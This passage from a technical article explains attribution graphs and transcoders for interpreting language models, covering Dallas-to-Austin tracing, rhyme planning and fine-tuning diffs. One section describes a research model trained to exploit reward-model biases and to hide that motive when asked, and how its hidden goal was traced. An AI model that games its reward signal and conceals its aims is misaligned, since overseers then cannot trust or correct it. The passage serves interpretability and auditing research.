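where I is the identity matrix. When there are several output nodes, the program weights each one by its probability. It then ranks the nodes and keeps the most influential ones until they account for 80% of the total, and afterwards prunes the edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

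Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, and the size of the graph depends heavily on them. For a prompt that asks 18L to finish the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", the graph has 236 nodes at a node threshold of 95%, 55 at the default of 80% and 27 at 70%. Pruning removes the weakest nodes first, so a behaviour that depends on many weak routes may look narrower than it is. A judgement of breadth based on a graph is therefore more reliable if it holds at different thresholds.

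Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the output tokens they promote, then group features that play the same role into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, 18L has three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters in that prompt, so the three features form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for all the cases they wanted to describe.

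Grouping features also affects how we measure the processing that two prompts share. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word is appropriate. The model may therefore use similar steps on two prompts even when few individual features are active on both, so counting shared features would underestimate how much processing the prompts share. Supernodes reduce this problem, but the result then depends on the researcher's judgement about which features belong together.

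### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 98%. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

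Lindsey and colleagues grouped the main features into six supernodes. Three of them, "capital", "state" and "Dallas", respond to words in the prompt or to the concepts behind them. One "capital" feature, for example, also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The "Texas" supernode contains features for various contexts related to Texas, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The features in "say a capital" promote the names of capital cities in general, and those in "say Austin" promote that one word. A "say Austin" feature may seem to represent something else in other texts. One responds to landmarks in central Texas, but they put it in this group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most strongly.

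The graph for "Austin" contains these routes:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the logit for "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.
- A shortcut runs directly from the "Dallas" features to the "say Austin" features, without passing through "Texas".

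According to the graph, the model used a two-step inference and a direct association at once, even for this simple answer. This makes it hard to classify a behaviour as one or the other.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects. To suppress a supernode, they set its features to −2 times their original values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

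These results support the idea that the model handles the place and the type of answer separately. They don't distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut, because both start at the "Dallas" features. A better test is to leave "Dallas" alone and change only the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gave a similar graph with "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model now answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability.

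*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports four more swaps of this kind, all on the Dallas prompt:

| Features inserted in place of "Texas" | Strength of insertion | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

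A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce these answers. The later part of the network must be able to retrieve the capital of whatever place is represented. Places that are not American states needed a stronger insertion, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their features may fit less naturally into the mechanism that this prompt activates.

The swaps don't measure how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. The "Dallas" features were still active, so the shortcut was presumably still promoting "Austin", yet the model answered with the new state's capital. But setting a feature to −2 times its normal value both removes its support for "Austin" and suppresses that answer, which may have cancelled out the shortcut's effect. To estimate the shortcut's share, one could set the "Texas" features to exactly zero, insert nothing, and see how far the logit for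 "Austin" still exceeded those of other capitals. This would work only if the "Texas" features captured all the model's information about the state.

Lindsey and colleagues present the Dallas example as a success, but they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that the method can reveal a two-step inference, but not that it usually does.

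### Constrained patching

Changing a CLT feature in the original model is harder than changing a neuron, because the feature writes to many layers. Adding its decoder vector at each layer as the model runs risks counting the same effect twice. For example, if the original MLP in layer 3 responds partly to what layer 2 wrote, a change at layer 2 already alters layer 3's output, and adding the feature's vector for layer 3 on top would exaggerate the change.

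Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the model normally and record the output of every MLP.
2. They choose an end layer and run the model again. Up to that layer, they set each MLP's output to its recorded value plus the change in what the feature writes there.
3. After the end layer, the remaining MLPs run as usual and can respond to the altered stream.

They keep the attention patterns fixed at their normal values. An alternative, iterative patching, lets other features respond within the patched layers too, but it repeatedly converts between the residual stream and the CLT's features, which can make errors cascade.

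Some of the agreement between a graph and the results of interventions is automatic. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, and an experimenter suppresses A. If B is at or before the end layer, its response has to match the graph, because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and attention patterns as the edge from A to B. The changes in C and the output are the real test of the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the output, which don't depend on how the CLT describes the model's activity.

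The choice of end layer can also show where a feature takes effect. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG" with 99% probability. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for the separate letters, and these activate features that promote "DA" and then "DAG". Reversing the sign of the "Group" features cut the probability of "DAG" to 1% and made "ADA" the most likely answer, at 85%.

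The "Analytics" features are active early, but in the graph they act mainly through the letter and acronym features, which are in layer 13 and later. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues patched each "Analytics" feature to a large negative value from layer 1 onwards, trying every possible end layer. If the patch ends at layer 12, the letter and acronym features can respond to the missing A, so the probability of "DAG" should fall sharply. If it ends near the last layer, the MLP outputs that would have carried this response stay close to their recorded values, so only the direct effect of "Analytics" on the output remains. The patches worked best when they ended before the layers that contain the acronym features, as expected from the graph.

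A sweep like this can help distinguish the chat reflex from the role goal in the painkiller example. If an early feature directly raises the logit for "Please", extending the patch to the last layer would not weaken its effect, because there is no later step to block. If the feature works by changing how later layers represent the situation, its effect should shrink once the patch covers those layers. However, a CLT feature can write to late layers by itself, so an apparently direct effect may be several successive steps in the original model that the CLT has combined into one.

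Researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. In the acronym prompt, reversing the "say _A" supernode, which contains a single feature, had little effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a visible one. Ameisen and colleagues also usually report results for the end layer that produced the largest effect. Their experiments therefore show that a set of features can change the output in the predicted direction, but the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to how much those features normally contribute.

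### Per-layer transcoders and open-source tools

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders. Each layer has its own transcoder, whose features write only to that layer's MLP output. Per-layer transcoders have far fewer decoder vectors than a CLT with the same number of features and are easier to train, but their graphs contain longer chains because a feature cannot contribute directly to later layers' MLP outputs. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, but academic groups can do it for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

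Most researchers can avoid this expense by using transcoders that others have already trained. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, then calculates, prunes and displays the graph. It also runs interventions. People who don't program can use it through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library called Attribute.

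To compare two possible answers, a researcher can use circuit-tracer to trace the difference between two tokens' logits instead of the logit of a single token. An ordinary graph for "Please" would include many features that raise the logits of all polite openings, or of all English words. A graph for the logit of "Please" minus the logit of a number would largely cancel these out and leave the features that favour a warning over a dose.

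Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment with the small version of Gemma 2. The graph again contained "Texas" features between Dallas and the answer. They set these to −4 times their normal values and the "California" features to 10 times theirs, patching layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The effect is in the same direction as in Haiku, but much weaker despite the stronger intervention. The smaller model also gave "Austin" a lower probability before the intervention.

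PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists the models for which transcoders are available in version 0.5.0:

| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |

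The same version added support for a type of transcoder that makes it possible to use the tuned model Llama 3 8B Instruct, according to Decode Research's *Releases* page.

Gemma 3 is the most convenient of these for comparing base and tuned models, because the list includes transcoders for both its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. But the two sets don't necessarily contain matching features, so a feature that appears in only one graph may reflect a difference between the transcoders rather than the models. The library's demonstrations also apply transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 to the tuned version. This keeps the features the same, but they describe what the base model's MLPs do. If fine-tuning has changed an MLP, much of the change may end up in the error nodes, where it can't be traced further.

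## What integrated and hard-wired behaviours look like in a graph

If a model reaches a word through many learned steps, its attribution graph should contain long routes from the prompt to that word, while a direct link from a cue to the word should appear as a short route. Researchers prune these graphs using a matrix that adds up routes of every length, so they can split the total by length to see how much of a decision came through short routes.

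### Influence by path length

As in pruning, each entry of the matrix A is one source's share of a target node's input, and Aᵏ adds up all the routes with k edges. Edges only run towards later layers, so routes have a maximum length, and every power of A above that length is zero.

Multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) cancels every term except I, which is why the influence matrix has a short formula:

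B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues stop the series after a chosen number of edges and count only the influence that starts at the prompt's tokens. Comparing the totals for successive cut-offs gives p(k), the share of this influence that travels along routes of exactly k edges. Then

mean path length = Σ k · p(k)

The mean path length is also the average number of steps in a random walk back through the graph, counting only walks that reach a token. Each walk starts at the output and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share, until it reaches a token or an error node. In one example graph made with a CLT of 10 million features, about 61% of the influence came from tokens and the rest from error nodes. Longer routes have more chances to reach an error node, so the average probably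 favours short routes.

Here are two invented graphs for the word "Please" in the painkiller example. In both, a two-edge route runs from the drug's name through a single feature to "Please", and a four-edge route passes through features for medicine, danger and caution. Only the shares differ:

| Graph | Two-edge route | Four-edge route | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly direct | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 |
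| Mostly indirect | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 |

In the mostly direct graph, the entry linking the drug's name to "Please" is 0.8 in A², 0.2 in A⁴ and zero in all other powers of A. The corresponding entry of B is 1 in both graphs, so total influence does not distinguish them.

Reading a path length of 2.4 as hard-wired and 3.6 as integrated is an inference, not an established test. Ameisen and colleagues introduced path length to measure how hard a graph is to understand, since a shorter chain has fewer links to interpret. Path length also depends on the kind of transcoder used to build the graph. For one prompt, the average was 2.3 with a CLT, which merges repeated steps, and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. That gap is larger than the one between the two invented graphs, so a comparison makes sense only between graphs built with the same kind of transcoder.

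Even with the same transcoder, path length describes the whole computation, not just the part that training added. The late rule from the painkiller example would have a high mean path length because its one new neuron reads features at the end of long chains, all of which existed before tuning.

The evidence for influence itself is better. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. A feature's total influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did. Each feature's influence on later features also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing that feature. Indirect routes therefore capture something about the original model that direct edges miss, although these tests don't check whether the routes have the right number of steps.

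### A model with a hidden goal

The clearest example of both kinds of behaviour comes from a model that Marks and colleagues (2025) trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The training data included fictional documents reporting that a study had found many such flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on some of these biases and held others back as a test. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

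During this training, the model also became more likely to act on the held-back biases and on new ones described in the prompt. It seemed to have learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models. The strategy was hard to discover from outside. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 biases to find and that some auditing teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

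Lindsey and colleagues knew about the goal and looked for it in the model's features. They trained a new CLT on pretraining data, which included the fictional documents but no chats. One feature represented the idea of reward-model bias. In the pretraining data, it was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or the biases.

They then tried 100 short questions and statements in chat format, and the feature was active on all of them, whatever the topic. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features related to the biases followed the same pattern, with each active on between 19% and 100% of the chat prompts and at most 3% of the plain ones. The CLT was not trained on any chats, so it can't have learned this link from its own training data. Fine-tuning had apparently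 linked something the model learned from documents to its role as the assistant.

**Poems.** One of the held-back biases is a supposed preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues never trained the model to write these "meta-poems", yet it added one to about 85% of sampled responses to a request for a one-line poem. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "And", which began the extra verse. The bias features were active mainly because of features for the chat format and for AI. The bias features and poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text, some of which promoted "And now". When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features, the probability of a meta-poem fell from about 48% to about 12%.

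**Law schools.** After listing the best law schools, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Giving the emergency number was a held-back bias for legal topics, and encouraging voting was a trained bias for political ones. In the graph, the bias features and a group of law-related features promoted openings for this advice, such as "remember" and "by the way". They also activated features for contacting the authorities and for civic engagement. Inhibiting the bias features reduced 9-1-1 advice to 6% of completions and eliminated voting advice, so the same small set of features was driving both.

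Asked in chat for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", a bias it had been trained to have. The bias features only weakly raised the logit for "chocolate", both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the support came from features unrelated to chocolate or reward models, such as those for herbs and aromatics, which fed directly into the output. Lindsey and colleagues call this a "hardwired" bias towards chocolate in any recipe. Even so, negative steering on the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

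### Why one model has both

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training on chocolate built direct links from recipes to the word "chocolate" and also strengthened the general mechanism for pleasing reward models. Both changes would have raised the model's reward. The model never practised writing a meta-poem, so nothing in training would have built a direct link from poems to "And now". That habit had to come from a mechanism it shared with behaviours the model did practise.

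Training a model to do something doesn't always produce a dominant direct route. The model had also been trained to tell people to vote, yet that advice disappeared when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features. This may be because the trained bias applied to political discussions, while the traced answer was about law schools. A direct link from politics to voting might exist but not be active in that answer.

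A weak route could change the answer in the chocolate experiment because the model only needs one token to score higher than the others. Suppose the recipe features add 5 to the logit for "chocolate", the bias features add 1, and "vegetables" has a logit of 5.5. Chocolate wins by 0.5. Without the bias features, which supply only a sixth of its score, it loses by 0.5. Negative steering can also subtract more than the features normally add. The experiment therefore shows that the bias features can decide a close case, but it doesn't measure how much they usually contribute. In a dessert recipe, where chocolate would probably have a larger lead, the direct routes alone might be enough.

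Removing the chat format should help separate the two mechanisms. The bias features are almost always inactive on plain text, so if the tuned model still favours chocolate in plain-text recipes more than its base model does, the direct routes are the likely cause. The integrated mechanism would then seem less resistant to this change than the hard-wired one, because it depends on the model being in the assistant's role.

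Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, could make this comparison. It runs the base and tuned models on the same text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. On models with injected biases, one pass without targeted questions revealed tokens related to more than a third of the biases.

A token whose score rises even on unrelated text may reflect a hard-wired adjustment, but an early feature that is active everywhere could also raise it through several steps. Diff Mining uses only the final scores, so an attribution graph would still be needed to tell these apart. Lindsey and colleagues present graphs for only three prompts from this model, which show that the two mechanisms can coexist but not how common either is.

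### Plans that precede the output

A model might also plan a word well before producing it. An adjustment at that word's output stage could not explain the plan, so planning is a good place to look for integrated behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word.

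The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the phrase leading up to "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering had an effect only at the line break.

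Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The cross-layer transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of planning, with two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that suits the word. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But it would produce "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation meets only the first condition.

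Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The largest model's graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an" before the model had written either word. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features, but far fewer of them were active when the models made mistakes.

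Hanna and Ameisen also measured how much of the total influence from the prompt to the output passed through the planning features. The share was small, probably because most of the influence promoted articles in general rather than "a" or "an" specifically. The share was larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to. Setting the features to zero made correct answers less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes. Both interventions had an effect almost only on sentences that needed "an", where the model has to overcome its bias toward the more common "a".

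Hanna and Ameisen had to rule out the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features happen to write a vector that raises the logit for "an", which would be a direct link to the output and not a plan. To test this, they changed the planning features again while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Removing the features now did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Much of their effect must therefore have passed through later features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". This is a more convincing test of depth than mean path length, because it blocks the indirect routes in the original model and measures how much of the effect is lost.

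The same models planned much less in poetry. The largest completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme, but it usually began the second line without a plan and retrieved the sound it needed from the first line only near the end. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the words leading up to the old and new rhymes. A model steered towards the new rhyme was equally likely to produce it after either set of words, so the new words did not suit the new rhyme any better. A few graphs showed planning over short phrases, such as "in the night".

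Other researchers disagree about how common rhyme planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call it universal. They steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete the second line. The models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had been leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen instead keep the first line and test whether the new words help more than the old ones.

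Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a simple classifier can read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they patched in the activity there from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly. Patching its residual stream at layer 33 redirected 63% of completions to the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, across five pairs of prompts). Five attention heads accounted for most of this effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect, but patching the rhyming word at the end of the first line worked at every layer.

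These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate steering at the rhyming word from steering at the line break. Steering at the rhyming word may create a plan, or it may only change the sound the model looks up at the end of the next line. Steering at the line break is better evidence of a plan, since the line break has no sound to look up. Rhyming is therefore another case where models can produce similar text by different mechanisms, and where finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

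### Predicting mistakes from a graph's structure

The cases so far depend on researchers reading individual graphs. If statistics such as path length reflect how a model is working, they should also predict something about its behaviour across thousands of graphs.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether such statistics can predict mistakes in reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in written steps and made a graph at the end of each step. From each graph they calculated three groups of statistics:

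- global statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
- node statistics, such as the strength and influence of features and how they are spread across layers
- topological statistics, such as the density of connections and the shortest route from the prompt to the output

They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The table shows its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The other methods used the model's output scores or internal activity without building a graph.

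| Task | Graph statistics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about mistakes, but not enough to detect them reliably. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps also flagged 37% of the correct ones. The patterns were also specific to each task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on the school maths problems, worse than the best method that didn't use graphs. Any threshold for calling a graph "deep" might be just as hard to transfer between behaviours.

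Path length contributed little. Removing the topological statistics, which include path lengths, lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3%. The groups may overlap, so the small drop doesn't prove that path length is uninformative, but it gives no reason to prefer path length to simpler measures.

In one example, Zhao and colleagues used the classifier's most important statistics to find a possible cause of an arithmetic mistake. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied by 7 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. The mistake therefore depended on this late feature, but the experiment doesn't show why the feature became active.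 Its activity could have depended on any of the earlier layers.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using path length as a measure of depth. It compares 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets, whose questions a model has to answer from several retrieved passages. Its graphs combine the features at each token position, and it measures the longest route instead of the average. Correct answers had longer routes, more activity in the middle layers and influence spread over more nodes. Incorrect answers relied more on early layers, so what the paper calls "shallow" processing is not the same as a late adjustment to the output.

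The graphs for correct answers also had denser connections, which may explain part of the difference in length, because adding connections to a graph can lengthen its longest route but never shorten it. Researchers also disagree about what a long route means. Guo and colleagues associate it with multi-step reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues expected that a model was ignoring its instructions if even the shortest route from the prompt to the output was long.

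*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on tests of instruction-following, programming and mathematics, and built detailed graphs for 23 of them. No single structural measure divided the failures into clear groups.

All three studies sort graphs by the success or type of the answer, which doesn't reliably show whether a behaviour is integrated, because a model can reach a right answer through a memorised link or a wrong one through a long chain of reasoning. To test path length as a measure of integration, researchers would need models whose mechanisms they already know. They could train one model to recommend chocolate through a direct link and another to recommend it through a general goal, then check whether someone who hasn't been told which is which can identify them from their graphs.

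## Tracing only what fine-tuning added

An attribution graph of a tuned model shows the steps behind an output, but not which of them came from tuning. In the painkiller example, the graph would not show that the late rule's neuron is new and that its input features existed before tuning.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model reads where several objects are ("The apple is in Box F") and then names the contents of one box. In the base model, Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads could match the whole model's accuracy of 66%. Goat-7B, a version trained further on arithmetic, scored 82%, and a separate search there found a circuit of 175 heads. This larger circuit contains roughly the whole base circuit, and those 72 heads alone still gave 73% accuracy in Goat-7B. Someone who traced only Goat-7B might mistakenly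 credit the whole circuit to the arithmetic training.

Comparing lists of heads doesn't fully solve the problem, because a head that joins a circuit during tuning may only duplicate what other heads in the circuit already did. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports such heads in GPT-2. Comparing layers can miss changes altogether. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The connections responsible were in much the same layers before and after instruction tuning, but tuning changed which individual connections mattered most.

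Researchers could also build a graph for each model with the same transcoder and subtract one from the other. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tried this on the small version of Gemma 2, using the unedited model's transcoder. They edited the weights to change a single fact, so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. On prompts about the edited fact, the graph's replacement score, which measures how much of the influence runs through features rather than error nodes, fell by about 0.3. On prompts about other subjects, it hardly changed. The error nodes had therefore absorbed much of the change that the comparison was meant to show. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the score.

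A crosscoder learns a single set of features from the activity of both the base and fine-tuned models. Researchers treat a feature as specific to one model if it contributes strongly to reconstructing that model's activity and weakly to reconstructing the other's. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some apparent differences come from the crosscoder's own training, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning.

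### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the difference directly. They start from the tuned model, put the base model's MLP back into every layer, and run a small transcoder beside it. This transcoder, the adapter, has to supply whatever tuning added to the MLP's output. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ and x(ℓ) is the stream entering that layer's MLP, then

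x(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention_tuned(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = x(ℓ) + MLP_base(x(ℓ)) + T(x(ℓ))

where T is the adapter:

T(x) = D · ReLU(E x + b) + c

E and D hold the features' encoder and decoder vectors, as in a CLT. The constants b and c are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts only the adapters, so every adapter feature describes part of the change in the MLPs. The features don't have to describe what the base MLPs do, because the base MLPs are still in the model.

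The training uses four kinds of loss. Below, "the adapter model" means the tuned attention, base MLPs and adapters combined, and KL measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another.

- The output loss is the KL between the tuned model's probabilities and the adapter model's.
- The hidden-state loss is Σ ‖ĥ(ℓ) − h(ℓ)‖² / ‖h(ℓ)‖², where ĥ is the adapter model's stream and h is now the tuned model's.
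- The bridging loss runs one model up to layer ℓ and the other from there to the end, then compares the result with the tuned model's probabilities. It covers both orders.
- The sparsity loss is Σ ‖d(i)‖ · a(i), which is like the CLT's but without the tanh.

The bridging loss matters because a stream can be numerically close to the correct one and still lack a small component that later layers depend on. When Hu and colleagues trained one adapter without this loss, the hidden-state error stayed very low, but the output moved further from the tuned model's, most of all when adapter layers replaced only the end of the network. Computing the loss at every layer would take too much compute, so each training step computes it at one randomly chosen layer.

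They trained adapters for two pairs of models. In the smaller pair, the base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the tuned model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from here on). The tuned model is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out long working before it answers. Its developers made it by distillation, training the base model to imitate 800,000 samples from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The other pair is the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the tuned model QwQ-32B.

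The table shows how often each model's top choice for the next token differed from that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The hybrid is the tuned model with base MLPs and no adapters. For the last row, Hu and colleagues retrained the hybrid's MLPs without a sparsity requirement, which roughly indicates the best possible result with their training data.

| Model | Different top choice |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
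| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Adapter model, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| Adapter model, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

A typical transcoder for a full MLP needs 20 to 200 active features per token, so the change that tuning made is much easier to describe than the full MLP. The adapter model can also write whole answers. With 1.4 active features per token, it averaged 55.2% on four reasoning benchmarks and its responses ran to about 7,200 tokens, while the hybrid averaged 29.4% and its responses ran to about 1,200. On the larger pair, the adapter model's accuracy nearly matched the tuned model's.

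Most of what tuning changed in the MLPs has little to do with the visible style of a reasoning model. A language model sorted the adapter features by the texts that activated them and the tokens they promoted. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content (mathematics, science or code), and only 9% were related to reasoning habits such as double-checking. Removing the reasoning features shortened responses by about 4,400 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with about 1,200 tokens and 1.7 points for the technical features. Per point of accuracy lost, removing the reasoning features therefore shortened responses by about twice as much.

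### Why the model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" before going back over their work. They could do this because a check found a problem, or out of a habit picked up from the training transcripts.

Hu and colleagues traced one such "Wait" in a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 is b + 7 and 97 is 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly concludes that the sum is 70, and its most likely next token is "Wait".

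Unlike an ordinary attribution graph, the graph for this token has only the input tokens, the adapter features and the output as nodes, and its edges pass through the base model's weights, including its MLPs. An edge between two adapter features can therefore include a good deal of computation by base MLPs. The number of features along a route counts only steps that involve a learned change, unlike path length in an ordinary graph.

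The features that contributed most to the logit for "Wait" directly promote hesitation words. Hu and colleagues call them hesitation output features. Very few other adapter features fed into them, and those were mainly template features, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the user's message and at the start of the assistant's turn. The rest of the input to the hesitation output features came directly from the token embeddings through base-model weights. Earlier hesitation words in the response also raised the logit for "Wait", probably because the base model tends to repeat patterns in its context.

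The proposed answer, "70", did not contribute meaningfully, and the graph contained no adapter features for verifying a result or expressing uncertainty. Hu and colleagues found similar graphs for a "Wait" in the middle of a solution and a "Wait" after the model found a typo in the prompt.

To test this account, they collected all the hesitation output features and template features. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, and found 4,812. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest activations fell on the same position in the chat format, and found 811. Together these make up about 5,600 of the adapter's 229,000 features, or 2.5%. They then generated new responses after either removing these features from the full adapter or adding them to the hybrid.

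| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without either kind | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
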